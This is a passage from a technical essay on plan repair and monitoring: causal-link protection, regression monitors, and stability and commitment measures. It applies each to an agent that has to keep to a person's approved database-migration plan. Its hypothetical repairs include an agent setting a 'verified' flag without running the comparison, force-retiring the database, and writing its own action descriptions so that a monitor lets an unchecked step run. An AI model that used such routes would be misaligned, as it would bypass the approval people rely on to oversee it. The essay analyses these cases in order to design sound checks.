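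Woods and colleagues also split the weak property according to how early the planner reacts. Under the necessary version, an inserted step violates a link only if it certainly adds or deletes the condition. Under the possible version, a step violates the link if it might add the condition once the planner has filled in its details. In their example, a robot that can hold only one thing at a time picks up a cup in order to put it on a table. The planner inserts another pickup between these steps without yet deciding what the robot will pick up. If it is the cup, the new pickup replaces the original one as the step that supplies the link's condition. If it is anything else, the robot is no longer holding the cup. The planner can therefore abandon this plan immediately.

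This early reaction is safe only for conditions like *holding*, which can't be true of two things at once. For other conditions, the planner might discard a plan that would have worked. An approval system could use the possible version to warn the person of a likely conflict before the agent finishes its repair.

### The cost of dropping redundant steps

Step 3 of the check takes little computation if the steps are in a fixed order, because the program goes through the plan once from the end. It doesn't find every redundant step. If the agent moves the snapshot to another disk and then moves it back, both moves are justified, because the second is the last step to add *snapshot* and the first supplies what the second needs. The agent could remove both moves together without breaking the plan, but not either one alone.

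Finding all such groups is much harder. Fink's *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies* describes four kinds of justified plan, gives algorithms for three, and proves that finding the fourth, the best possible one, is NP-complete. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) summarises the results for plans whose steps are in a fixed order. A program can test in polynomial time whether such a plan still works without some given steps, but deciding whether any removable group exists is NP-complete.

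Working backward takes less computation and is also safer for an approval. In repair 2, both SNAPSHOT and FETCH-NIGHTLY appear in the list of steps. A program that looked for any removable step could drop FETCH-NIGHTLY, because according to the list SNAPSHOT has already supplied *snapshot*, and the remaining steps would match the approved plan. It would make this mistake unless someone had listed the disk failure as an event that deletes *snapshot*. A program that works backward keeps FETCH-NIGHTLY because it is the last supplier of *snapshot*, whether or not the failure is listed. This method occasionally raises a false alarm, as when the agent moves the snapshot away and back.

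Partly ordered plans are even harder. A program can delete one step and check in polynomial time whether the rest of the plan works with its existing orderings. But Olz and Bercher prove that the problem becomes NP-complete, even for a single given step, if the program may add orderings after the deletion to make the shorter plan work. In one of their examples, a step supplies conditions to two others. The remaining steps can supply those conditions, but only in a suitable order, and larger plans may have very many orders to consider. An agent can avoid this difficulty by fixing the order of its repair before the check.

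### Does protecting links make planning easier?

Woods and colleagues tested protection on the three-disk Towers of Hanoi, with all disks starting on one peg and finishing on another. They varied the order in which the planner dealt with the disks and counted nodes expanded, meaning the partial plans it examined. They also compared breadth-first search, which gives abstract and detailed plans equal priority, with Left-Wedge, which favours more detailed plans but still considers the rest. The table shows results with no protection and with the possible version of the weak property.

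| Order of disks | Breadth-first, no protection | Breadth-first, protection | Left-Wedge, no protection | Left-Wedge, protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large, medium, small | 471 | 471 | 57 | 57 |
| large, small, medium | 1,112 | 729 | 828 | 531 |
| medium, large, small | 550 | 149 | 1,009 | 78 |
| medium, small, large | 918 | 636 | 5,170 | 2,672 |
| small, large, medium | 1,771 | 904 | 168 | 5,232 |
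| small, medium, large | 3,142 | over 6,000 | 963 | over 6,000 |

TWEAK, the planner that ABTWEAK extends, needed 379 nodes without abstraction. Woods and colleagues consider the first three orders good because they leave the small disk, which is easy to move, until later. For these orders, protection reduced the breadth-first average from 711 nodes to 450, and protection with Left-Wedge averaged 222 nodes.

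They conclude that protection dramatically reduces efficiency under poor orders. Their figures only partly support this, since breadth-first search did better with protection in two of the three poor orders. But with the order small, medium, large, neither search finished within 6,000 nodes under protection, and with the order small, large, medium, protection increased Left-Wedge's search from 168 nodes to 5,232.

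In the worst order, the planner decides first where the small disk goes. The first three plans it finds for that disk don't lead to a solution, but the fourth does. Protection prevents the planner from correcting an early choice while it works on the larger disks. An approved plan could cause the same trouble if it fixed incidental details, such as which storage disk holds the snapshot, because the agent would then have few or no repairs that pass. A three-disk puzzle can't show how often this would happen with real tasks.

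Enforcing protection also takes some time. In *On the Implementation and Evaluation of AbTweak*, Yang, Tenenberg and Woods (1995) report that with the best order and Left-Wedge, where no violations occur, the planner took 38.2 seconds with protection and 30.5 without.

### Some abstract plan will work, but perhaps not the approved one

Yang and Tenenberg state a guarantee for ABTWEAK that if a problem has a detailed solution, then some abstract plan refines monotonically into a solution, whatever criticalities the preconditions have. The guarantee does not extend to every abstract plan.

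The proof in Yang and colleagues' longer account starts with any detailed solution, deletes the low-level preconditions and drops the unjustified steps. The result is still a correct plan at the abstract level, because deleting preconditions can't make a working plan fail. By definition, the detailed solution is a monotonic refinement of this abstract plan. Because the proof derives the abstract plan from the solution, it doesn't show that a plan somebody chose beforehand can be refined this way.

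Suppose SNAPSHOT needs free disk space, a detail below the approved level, and none is left. The agent can still run STREAM and FORCE-RETIRE. The abstract plan made of those two steps refines into a solution, so the theorem holds even though the approved plan does not refine into one.

A planner that stuck to a single abstract plan might never finish, because there is no general way to detect that the plan can't be filled in. ABTWEAK therefore divides its effort between filling in one abstract plan and looking for others. An agent with an approved plan needs the person's consent to move to a different abstract plan. Without that consent, it has to stay with the approved plan and may miss solutions.

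The proof does have one practical use, which is to show that if no abstract plan reaches the goal, no detailed plan does either. A program can then skip the details and tell the person that the task is impossible.

### ALPINE: choosing levels so that details can't interfere

Knoblock's system ALPINE prevents violations by choosing abstraction levels to achieve a property he calls ordered monotonicity. Under this property, only the original steps of any abstract plan add or delete the abstract conditions, however it is refined.

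In its simplest form, ALPINE's method has two rules. All effects of an action must be at the same level, and the action's preconditions must be at that level or lower. The program represents these constraints as a graph, merges conditions whose constraints form a cycle, and orders the resulting groups. A refined version considers only the effects relevant to the problem. In Knoblock's test domains, ALPINE built a hierarchy for a problem in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of processor time.

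The simple rules work well on the database example. RETIRE gives *retired* and deletes *old-online*, so these two conditions share a level. RETIRE needs *verified*, which can't be higher than *retired*. COMPARE needs *snapshot*, which can't be higher than *verified*, and SNAPSHOT needs *old-online*, which can't be higher than *snapshot*. Since *old-online* shares a level with *retired*, all four conditions must be at one level. *Loaded* must be there too, because it can't be higher than *retired* or lower than *snapshot*. *Writable* only has to be no higher than *loaded*, so ALPINE can put it below. The unseen detail then sits beneath the approved level, and UNLOCK can't disturb any approved link.

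Now suppose the agent can also run PRUNE, which frees disk space by deleting stored snapshots. PRUNE adds *free-space* and deletes *snapshot*, so *free-space* has to move up to the approved level. If the abstract plan leaves it out, achieving it later could undo something the person approved. A program could run this analysis before asking for approval and add such conditions to the plan the person sees.

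Ordered monotonicity covers steps that the planner inserts to satisfy low-level preconditions, so it is less helpful once an approved condition is lost. If the new database becomes read-only again, the agent can repeat UNLOCK without affecting the approved links. But if the snapshot disappears, each of the four repairs inserts a step that adds a condition at the approved level, so none of them, not even repair 1, is an ordered refinement.

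As Knoblock points out, the property also does not guarantee that a refinement exists. If an administrator blocks UNLOCK, the approved plan has no refinement, so it is trivially true that every refinement leaves the abstract conditions unchanged.

### The downward refinement property

*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes the missing guarantee. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, every abstract solution can be refined into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. An approved abstract plan would then be safe to rely on, because if the agent could do the task at all, it could do it as approved.

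The database example lacks the downward refinement property when disk space runs out. The approved plan is still correct at the abstract level, but the agent can't carry out SNAPSHOT, even though streaming still works in detail. The same problem is likely wherever two methods for a task depend on different resources. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) lists downward refinement among a set of very strong conditions that few real applications are likely to meet. Bacchus and Yang give sufficient conditions for the property that a program can check in polynomial time. They later built HIGHPOINT, a version of ALPINE whose hierarchies should come closer to having the property.

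Protection can still reduce search when a hierarchy lacks downward refinement. In their 1995 tests, Yang and colleagues changed the Hanoi puzzle so that none of its natural hierarchies had this property. Protection reduced the nodes expanded from 69 to 27 in one hierarchy, from 1,001 to 70 in another and from 1,001 to 84 in the last. The repeated 1,001 looks like a search limit. If so, the real savings were larger.

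Even a hierarchy that is ordered and has downward refinement can lead to a plan far longer than necessary. Backstrom and Jonsson construct problems with n conditions and give two such hierarchies for each, which differ only in which condition of each pair the planner handles first. With one hierarchy the planner finds a solution of n steps, but with the other its shortest solution has 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 steps. For 20 conditions, that is 20 steps against 2,046. ALPINE may choose either hierarchy.

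The solution is longer because the abstract plan puts its steps in an unfortunate order that the planner has to keep. An agent that keeps to an approved plan could likewise produce a repair that passes the check but takes a hundred times as many steps as a plan the person would gladly have accepted. The agent would therefore have reason to go back to the person both when it can't find a passing repair and when the one it finds is far longer than the alternatives.

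## Monitoring by regression: keeping the goal reachable without keeping the links

If ABTWEAK's definition is used as a check, a repair goes back to the person whenever a new step supplies an approved condition, even if the change is harmless. A program could instead ignore where each condition came from and test only whether the rest of the approved plan will still work. Muise, McIlraith and Beck take this approach in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*. They apply it to execution monitoring, which means observing the world while a plan runs and deciding whether the agent can carry on. Some partly ordered plans come with a list of causal links, but their method doesn't use it. They wanted to avoid unnecessary replanning, and nobody in their setting has approved the plan, but their results are still the best argument against insisting on links, because an agent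 can carry on after many unexpected changes without relying on them.

### Which part of the plan still works

A partly ordered plan stands for several sequences of steps. The database plan stands for two, because COMPARE can come before or after LOAD. Muise and colleagues call a plan viable in a given state if at least one of its sequences has an ending that the agent can run from that state to reach the goal. The ending can be anything from the last step alone to the whole sequence, and it can include steps the agent has already run.

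The method extends one for plans in a fixed order from Fritz and McIlraith's *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007). Before execution, a program regresses the goal through the last step, then regresses the result through the step before it, and so on back to the start of the plan. This gives the exact condition under which the plan works from each step onward. During execution, the monitor checks these conditions against the current state, from the last step backward, and runs the first step it finds whose condition holds. If none holds, the agent replans.

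A program could repeat this for every ordering of a partly ordered plan, but ten steps in no fixed order have 3,628,800 orderings. Muise and colleagues instead work backward through the plan. At each stage, their program considers separately each remaining step that could come last, regresses the current condition through that step and removes it from the plan. If different orders of the same steps lead to the same condition, the program continues from that condition only once. In one of their test domains, ten unordered steps produce only 1,023 distinct conditions.

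For the database plan, the program produces five cases:

| Steps left to run | What must be true now | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| RETIRE | *verified*, *loaded* | RETIRE |
| COMPARE, RETIRE | *snapshot*, *loaded* | COMPARE |
| LOAD, RETIRE | *snapshot*, *verified* | LOAD |
| COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE | *snapshot* | COMPARE or LOAD |
| all four | *old-online* | SNAPSHOT |

These conditions are closely related to the approved links. When LOAD and RETIRE are left, the table requires two facts, *snapshot* and *verified*, which links 3 and 4 carry forward. The other rows follow the same pattern. The method therefore keeps the facts that the links carry but not the names of the steps that produce them. Fritz and McIlraith similarly interpret the notes that older systems, including PRIAR, attached to their plans as an implicit form of goal regression.

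Muise and colleagues store the conditions in a decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one fact and has one branch for true and another for false. Each path ends either at the next step to run or at a marker showing that no condition holds. The program starts with the condition for the longest ending and adds those for successively shorter endings in front of it. Each addition means "if this condition holds, return its step; otherwise use the diagram built so far", so the agent always continues from the point with the fewest steps left among those whose conditions hold.

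### The lost snapshot and a colleague's copy

After the disk failure, only *old-online* is true. The condition for running all four steps holds, so the monitor returns SNAPSHOT, and the agent makes repair 1 without replanning. *Flexible Execution of Partial Order Plans with Temporal Constraints* (Muise, Beck and McIlraith) later extended the approach to plans with time constraints, again allowing the agent to repeat or omit parts of a plan.

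The monitor calls for a repair only if no part of the plan works, including the steps already run. Suppose, as in one of the PRIAR examples, that SNAPSHOT needs free space and the failed disk was the only one with room. The agent can't repeat SNAPSHOT, and every other row needs a fact that is now false, so the monitor calls for a repair.

Before anyone repairs it, a colleague uploads another copy of the old database to a different server, where COMPARE and LOAD can read it. *Snapshot* is true again, so the agent continues with COMPARE or LOAD and eventually retires the old database. Every step runs with its preconditions satisfied, but SNAPSHOT did not supply the copy. Stopping to ask the person would have achieved nothing if the copy is complete and current, but the person would have refused a test copy with half the customers missing.

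The agent would use the colleague's copy even if there were room for a new snapshot, because using the copy leaves three steps to run instead of four. The rule of taking the shortest ending thus leads the agent to use an unapproved source rather than repeat the approved step.

Losing the snapshot later, after COMPARE has run but before LOAD, is more dangerous. *Verified* is still true, because nothing in the model deletes it. Once a new copy appears, whether from the colleague or from a second SNAPSHOT, the condition for LOAD and RETIRE holds, and the agent loads a copy that it never compared with the checksums. ABTWEAK's definition rules out this repair, but a regression monitor would carry it out as normal execution.

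### How a link monitor responds

Reece and Tate (1994) build monitors directly from causal links in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*. Their records can name several possible suppliers for one condition. After the suppliers have run, the monitor raises an alarm if the condition changes before the consumer needs it.

Detecting a broken causal link early can save time. *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (Levine, 2012) gives an example in which a robot has 20 seconds to stack three blocks, and the middle block falls off after 6.5 seconds. A robot that checks preconditions only just before each step first picks up the top block, then has to put it down again, and finishes in 26 seconds. A robot that monitors the links responds immediately and finishes in 18.5 seconds.

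A regression monitor can detect the problem just as early, because its conditions include the facts that later steps need. But a link monitor covers only the plan from the current point onward, so a broken link calls for some response, such as a repair. Muise and colleagues' monitor also checks whether the plan would work from any other point, and if it would, the agent continues from there.

Reece and Tate's monitor is stricter than this but still doesn't fully protect the source of a condition. It tests whether *snapshot* has the right value, not which action produced it. If the colleague overwrites the original snapshot with another copy, *snapshot* stays true and the monitor raises no alarm. When it does raise one, the agent can respond by running a different action that produces the same condition. Reece and Tate warn that the new action could interfere with other steps, but they don't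 require it to be an approved source, so FETCH-NIGHTLY would qualify. To protect an approval, the monitor would also have to compare the producer in its record with whatever supplied the condition.

They do offer a rule that would suit approvals. The execution system need not report a failure to the planner if it can correct the failure while preserving the stated causal structure. If a person took the planner's place, the agent could repeat SNAPSHOT on its own but would have to report a switch to FETCH-NIGHTLY.

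### How many surprises the method tolerates

Muise and colleagues tested their method on five domains from the International Planning Competition: Depots, Driverlog, TPP, Rovers and Zenotravel. They compared it with Fritz and McIlraith's method for a plan in one fixed order. With the partly ordered plan, the agent could continue in 1 to 2.5 times as many states, depending on the problem. This measure is approximate because the count includes states that could never occur.

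They also report that the decision diagram was 2 to 17 times faster than checking conditions one by one, and 6 times faster on average. Both methods used the same fixed order and the same 500 random states per problem, so the speedup comes from storing the conditions in a diagram, not from the partial order. The time saved is sometimes only milliseconds.

Competition problems tend to leave little freedom in the order of steps, so Muise and colleagues designed three domains of their own:

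- In **Parallel**, the steps have no required order. As the number of steps rose from 2 to 10, the advantage in states covered grew exponentially.
- In **Dependent**, the simulation makes a random fact false before each step. Over 1,000 trials, the partly ordered plan always reached the goal, while the fixed order's success rate approached zero as plans grew longer.
- In **Tail**, the simulation makes random facts true, so the agent can sometimes skip ahead. On the largest problem, the partly ordered plan needed about a quarter as many steps as the fixed order.

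These domains show what the method can do under favourable conditions. The Tail result also raises a concern for approvals, because every skipped step is scored as a gain. If *verified* became true by accident, skipping COMPARE would improve the score.

None of these tests uses a link monitor as the baseline. *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (Lima, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers remove the orderings that come from causal links from a plan for delivery robots, but keep those that prevent steps from interfering with one another. Before each action, the program finds which remaining sequences can still reach the goal and chooses the one most likely to succeed. If somebody has already switched on a machine, for example, the robot can skip that step. The baseline follows the original orderings and replans when an action fails,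 a precondition is false or a time limit passes.

| Tasks | Average replans, causal orderings kept | Average replans, causal orderings removed | Success rate, kept | Success rate, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two deliveries | 1.6 | 0.9 | 98% | 98% |
| three deliveries | 2.0 | 0.9 | 97% | 94% |
| with deadlines | 2.9 | 0.7 | 97% | 91% |

Lima and colleagues ran 39 simulated tasks ten times each. Removing the causal orderings reduced replanning by 44% to 76%, but the robots failed slightly more often on the harder tasks. For tasks with deadlines, Lima and colleagues attribute the failures to the extra computing time. Their method also deletes steps that have already run, so the database agent would have to replan after losing its snapshot, even if it had plenty of free space.

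The benefit varies widely between domains. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, tested regression monitoring on eight domains, running each problem 10,000 times with one random change to the world per run. They conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time, but the success rates they report for one configuration are lower, averaging 37% on the smallest problem in each domain and 19% on the largest. Individual rates range from under 1% to 72%.

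Computation should seldom be an obstacle for approved plans. Muise and colleagues found that the number of conditions becomes unwieldy with more than about 15 unordered steps, and a person is unlikely to approve an abstract plan that long with no order. The decision diagram can also grow exponentially for a plan in a fixed order, although Muise and colleagues did not see this in their experiments.

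### Writing the source into the condition

In his thesis, *Exploiting Relevance to Improve Robustness and Flexibility in Plan Generation and Execution*, Muise (2014) calls something relevant if removing it would prevent the agent from achieving its objective. When a robot drives from one place to another, the amount of fuel is relevant and the colour of the fuel tank is not. By this standard, the source of the snapshot is also irrelevant, because neither the goal nor any precondition mentions it.

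A defender of regression could reply that the model is then incomplete, because if the source matters, it should be part of the condition. SNAPSHOT could make *snapshot-made-by-us* true, and COMPARE and LOAD could require that instead of *snapshot*. The colleague's upload would make *snapshot* true but not *snapshot-made-by-us*, so with no room for a new snapshot, the monitor would still trigger a repair. Similarly, COMPARE could make *verified-by-compare* true, and RETIRE could require it.

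A program can apply this to the four repairs by simulating the steps each repair adds and running the monitor on the resulting state.

| Repair | With the original conditions | With sources in the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | continues | continues |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | continues with the backup | repeats SNAPSHOT, or calls for a repair if it can't |
| 3: SET-FLAG | skips COMPARE | runs COMPARE before RETIRE, or calls for a repair if it can't |
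| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | goal reached | goal reached |

Repair 4 still passes unless the model's author also adds *verified-by-compare* to the goal.

The author also has to decide in advance which conditions must come from a particular source. A program could use the approved links to add the producer's name to every condition automatically, but the monitor would then reject even a perfect copy from a colleague, and the method would lose its tolerance for harmless surprises like this.

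Rules that derive one fact from others make such exceptions easier to write. For example, *acceptable-copy* could hold if SNAPSHOT made the copy or a colleague made it within the last hour. Little and Muise extend regression to these rules and cite earlier work that uses them to turn goals about the past into ordinary planning problems. An author could therefore require that COMPARE has run since the latest copy arrived.

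The labels must also become false at the right time. If the disk fails and *snapshot-made-by-us* remains true, the agent may treat the colleague's copy as its own. A new copy should also make *verified-by-compare* false. The author can add that effect to SNAPSHOT, but the colleague's upload isn't an action in the plan, so the program that observes the world has to make the label false in that case.

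Checking what made a fact true is harder than checking the fact itself. A program can confirm that a snapshot exists by looking for a file, but it needs something like a checksum recorded when SNAPSHOT finished to establish what made the file. Reece and Tate caution that their monitors are only as good as the system's sensing, which is true here too. The author must also control which actions can set a label. If the agent's language model writes its own action descriptions, it could list *verified-by-compare* as an effect of SET-FLAG, and the monitor would let RETIRE run without a check.

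## Plan stability: counting changed actions, and the reasons to keep a plan

A regression monitor shows whether the rest of a plan will still work, but not how far a repair departs from the plan it replaces. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) proposed a numerical measure of that difference. They took the word "stability" from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a comparison of repair methods for hierarchical planners. Fox and colleagues argued that stability is valuable in itself, partly because observers and cooperating agents rely on predictable plans. This is closer to why a person would want an approved plan kept than the usual reason, which is to save planning effort.

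Their measure counts the actions that appear in one plan but not the other. For an old plan π and a new plan π′:

D(π, π′) = |π − π′| + |π′ − π|

The first term counts the actions the agent drops, and the second counts those it adds. A related measure, action distance, divides the sum by the number of distinct actions across both plans, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

### Repair by local search

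Fox and colleagues based their repair method on LPG, a planner that uses local search to improve a flawed plan through small changes. If an action's precondition is unmet, LPG can add an action that supplies it or remove the action that needs it. For a repair, the search starts from the old plan, so much of that plan tends to survive.

For example, when the database agent loses its snapshot, COMPARE and LOAD each have an unmet precondition. Adding either SNAPSHOT (repair 1) or FETCH-NIGHTLY (repair 2) fixes both flaws.

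In experiments, Fox and colleagues found that repair preserved more of the old plan than replanning did and could also be faster. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites some of their figures. In DriverLog-Time, a test domain, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. These percentages cover only the first step, but Fox and colleagues also reported that as little as 15–20% of an original plan survived replanning. Repair's advantage grew with problem size.

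### The distance of each repair

When the disk fails, the database agent has already run SNAPSHOT, so it is natural to compare the repaired plan with the remaining steps: COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE.

| Repair | Drops | Adds | Stability distance | Action distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | nothing | SNAPSHOT | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | nothing | FETCH-NIGHTLY | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3: SET-FLAG | COMPARE | SNAPSHOT, SET-FLAG | 3 | 0.6 |
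| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE | STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | 5 | 1 |

This ranking is better than a count of surviving links in one respect, because it puts the repair that fakes the check further from the approved plan than the repair that uses last night's backup. A program that allowed a distance of at most 1 would return repairs 3 and 4 to the person. But it would accept both repair 1 and repair 2, since each adds a single action and the distance doesn't depend on which action was added.

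Comparing each repair with all four approved steps separates these two, but the distances become 0, 2, 2 and 6, so repairs 2 and 3 are now tied. This comparison also works badly after a late failure, because an agent that only has to retry RETIRE would get a distance of 3 for leaving out steps it had already completed.

A repair with a small distance can also lose the most important link. Suppose the snapshot survives but COMPARE keeps timing out. The agent leaves COMPARE in the plan and inserts SET-FLAG straight after it. All three remaining steps are kept, so the distance is 1, the same as for repair 1. But SET-FLAG is now the last step to supply *verified*, so the old database will go out of service whatever COMPARE finds.

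Sometimes the worse repair even has the smaller distance. If the snapshot disappears after COMPARE has run, only LOAD and RETIRE remain. A repair that takes a new snapshot and loads it unchecked has a distance of 1, while one that also checks the snapshot before loading it has a distance of 2.

The result also depends on the level of detail. If the agent replaces the 100 commands below SNAPSHOT with 100 different ones that do the same job, the distance counted in commands is 200. Replacing a five-command comparison with a single command that sets the flag gives a distance of only 6. A program protecting an approval would therefore have to count the steps the person saw. It would also have to count repetitions, because a measure that treats a plan as a set of actions gives a distance of 0 when the agent sends an approved payment twice.

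### Who relies on the old plan?

A limit on distance makes sense only if there is some reason to keep the old actions. Researchers had justified keeping a plan by the cost of rescheduling, the need to preserve commitments and the wish for users to accept the result. In the short paper *Replanning: a New Perspective* (ICAPS *Poster Session*, 2005), William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati (the latter had earlier designed PRIAR with Hendler) argue that all three reasons arise because the planner's model leaves out other agents, including people.

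In their example, Romeo plans to drive to a conference in Los Angeles, but the hotel burns down and the conference is cancelled. He still has a reason to go if he has arranged to meet his friend Bob there. Otherwise the trip is pointless, but a planner that minimizes changes keeps it in both cases. Even if he has arranged to meet Bob, the drive and a new hotel may cost far more than cancelling.

Keeping the old plan can also break a commitment. In another version, the conference goes ahead, but Romeo has forgotten his sneakers and won't walk more than 500 metres to any one place. He has agreed to meet Bob at noon at a science centre that is more than 500 metres from every other place he plans to visit. If a planner preserved as much of his walking tour as possible, he would often miss the meeting, because getting there requires new travel steps.

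Cushing and Kambhampati therefore propose making a new plan for a modified problem, in which each commitment becomes an extra goal with a reward for achieving it. Most are soft goals, which the planner may give up if the reward doesn't justify the actions needed, but a commitment with an infinite reward is a hard goal that every plan must achieve. The planner can then change any action as long as it respects the commitments.

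The second modification is to record the failure itself. If Romeo's car won't start, neither his location nor his goal has changed, so the old plan still looks valid. The planner has to record that driving this car no longer has any effect, or it will keep returning the same plan. The same kind of record would stop PRIAR from repeating SNAPSHOT on a faulty disk.

For the database, the person could make it a hard goal that COMPARE checks the copy before RETIRE runs. That would exclude repairs 3 and 4, but repair 2 would remain available unless the person also wanted a current copy. The agent would have more freedom than under a rule that protects every link, and it wouldn't need to count actions.

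Commitments can be hard to identify. When Bob asks for a meeting and Romeo agrees, both know what Romeo has promised, but a person who approves a four-step plan may never say which parts matter. Relying on a plan also differs from giving permission for it. Bob loses something if Romeo doesn't turn up. The person who approved COMPARE may have arranged nothing around it, but that doesn't give the agent permission to use SET-FLAG. Permission is therefore a second reason to keep to the plan, and an approval system that protected only what others rely on would not account for it.

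### Keeping resources in place of actions

In *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) consider agents that have their own goals and can't ask one another what to preserve. Each agent announces where it will leave shared resources only once, when it finishes planning. If its plan later fails, it doesn't know which resources the others are counting on, so Babli and colleagues have it reuse as many of the original objects as possible.

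In one of their examples, agent A announces that its van will be in a certain city at time 500. Agent B plans to use the van to reach a village on a road that trucks can't take. A's driver then becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A new driver could take a truck from the starting point (a stability distance of 10) or walk to the van first (a distance of 14). Taking the truck is more stable, but B then has no van and loses 368 time units, whereas walking to the van leaves B's plan intact.

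To prefer the second repair, Babli and colleagues compare the contents of actions. Two actions score 1 if they are the same kind of action, plus 1 for each object they share and 0.5 for each object replaced by another of the same type. The total is divided by the number of distinct items in the two actions, and the result is subtracted from 1 to give the distance. If both actions load the same package with the same driver at the same place but into different trucks, the score is 4.5 out of 6, so the distance is 0.25. The plan's commitment distance is the average distance from each action in the new plan to the closest action in the old plan.

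Commitment distance can distinguish between repairs that have the same stability distance. In a five-step delivery plan, replacing the truck gives a commitment distance of 0.270, and replacing both the truck and the driver gives 0.457. The stability distance is 10 in both cases because every action contains the truck.

Babli and colleagues tested the measure in 60 simulated trials, 20 in each of three domains. In every trial, agent A's plan failed, and they recorded whether A's repair made agent B's plan fail too.

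| Domain and method | Trials in which B's plan failed | Average time lost by A | Average time lost by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, replanning | 17 of 20 | 34.7 | 415.6 |
| Logistics, stability repair | 16 of 20 | 53.5 | 745.8 |
| Logistics, commitment repair | 7 of 20 | 134.4 | 94.5 |
| Rovers, replanning | 12 of 20 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Rovers, stability repair | 12 of 20 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Rovers, commitment repair | 12 of 20 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
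| Navigation, replanning | 13 of 20 | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Navigation, stability repair | 13 of 20 | 20.0 | 333.3 |
| Navigation, commitment repair | 0 of 20 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Commitment repair took more of A's time but saved B much more. Stability repair was hardly better for B than replanning, and in logistics it took more of B's time. This is evidence against the assumption that a plan with fewer changed actions is easier for other agents.

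The size of the benefit is less certain. Babli and colleagues designed the domains so that one agent's repair could disturb the other. Each method also ran on a different planner, so some of the difference may come from the planners. They acknowledge that when agents share no resources, commitment repair can make the first agent's plan longer without helping any agent.

They suggest that the measure would also help people, because unexpected changes confuse users and make them feel they have lost control, but they didn't test this. Reusing the same objects isn't enough for an approval. If COMPARE and SET-FLAG each take only the copy as a parameter, they share one item out of three, so their distance is 0.67, compared with 1 for two actions with nothing in common. The shared copy lowers the distance even though SET-FLAG never reads it.

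### A price on changing the plan

Tewari puts these considerations into one mathematical model, in a preprint dated November 2026. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. In the model, an agent with a broken plan can repair it, replan or abandon the goal, which includes handing the problem to a person. The three options are worth:

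- **Repair:** V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R(d)
- **Replan:** V − c_P − σD_P
- **Abandon:** W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available. Replanning achieves V, but a repaired plan may be worth Δ less. c_R and c_P are the effort of making the repair and the new plan, and D_R and D_P are their distances from the old plan, measured as Fox and colleagues do. σ is the loss that each changed action causes the people and agents who depend on the plan. The depth of the damage, d, is the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to recheck.

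As d grows, repair takes more work and its result gets worse. If replanning is better than abandoning, the agent repairs the plan when d is below some threshold and replans when d is above it. A higher σ raises the threshold, and if σ is high enough, the agent never replans.

Damage spreads along the dependencies between actions, because an action that relied on a broken one needs rechecking too. For a plan of n actions in which one breaks at random, the expected number to recheck, including the broken one, is

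1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. In the approved database plan, COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE depend on SNAPSHOT, and RETIRE also depends on COMPARE and LOAD. That makes five pairs, so the expected number is 1 + 5/4 = 2.25. For twelve actions in a single chain it is 6.5, but for three separate chains of four it is only 2.5. Plans with many parallel parts can therefore take more damage before replanning becomes worthwhile.

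This is a worst-case count, as Tewari acknowledges, because a substitute with the same effect may leave the later actions intact. An approval check may still need the worst case. SET-FLAG has the same effect as COMPARE, so a check that treated it as a harmless substitute would not recheck RETIRE, even though the person would want it to.

The model also gives the smallest σ, the penalty per unit of distance, at which the agent should keep a worse plan. Suppose repair 4 counts as the fresh plan and is worth 8 units more than repair 1 after accounting for planning effort. Repair 4 has a distance of 5 and repair 1 has a distance of 1, so the agent should choose repair 1 only if σ is at least 8/(5 − 1) = 2.

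This shows a weakness in using a penalty to protect an approval. With any finite penalty, the agent will drop the check if the gain is large enough. And because repairs 1 and 2 are the same distance from the original plan, no penalty can make the agent choose a new snapshot if fetching the backup uses fewer resources.

Tewari's result about free replanning bears directly on agents that run on language models, which can write a new plan with little effort. If σ, the penalty on changing the plan, is zero, the threshold falls to zero as c_P, the term for replanning effort, approaches zero. The agent then replans after every disturbance, provided a new plan is better than abandoning the goal. When replanning takes almost no effort, only the disruption to others can justify keeping a worse plan. Tewari presents this as the first formal statement of Cushing and Kambhampati's argument, but it follows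 almost directly from the payoffs, since c_P and σ are the only terms that can favour repair. The model leaves out a person's right to decide unless somebody includes it in σ.

Tewari also considers a fixed cost of re-approval for any change. Repair and replanning both incur it, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It would affect the choice if a program could certify that the original approval still covers some repairs. Repair 1 would then avoid the cost and repair 4 would not, so the agent would have a reason to look for a repair that the program can certify.

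When disruptions recur, the model also penalizes "patch debt", the number of repairs since the last fresh plan, and the agent eventually rebuilds the plan. A series of small repairs can also replace every approved step without exceeding the limit on changes if a program compares each repair only with the plan just before it. The program should compare each repair with the plan that the person approved.

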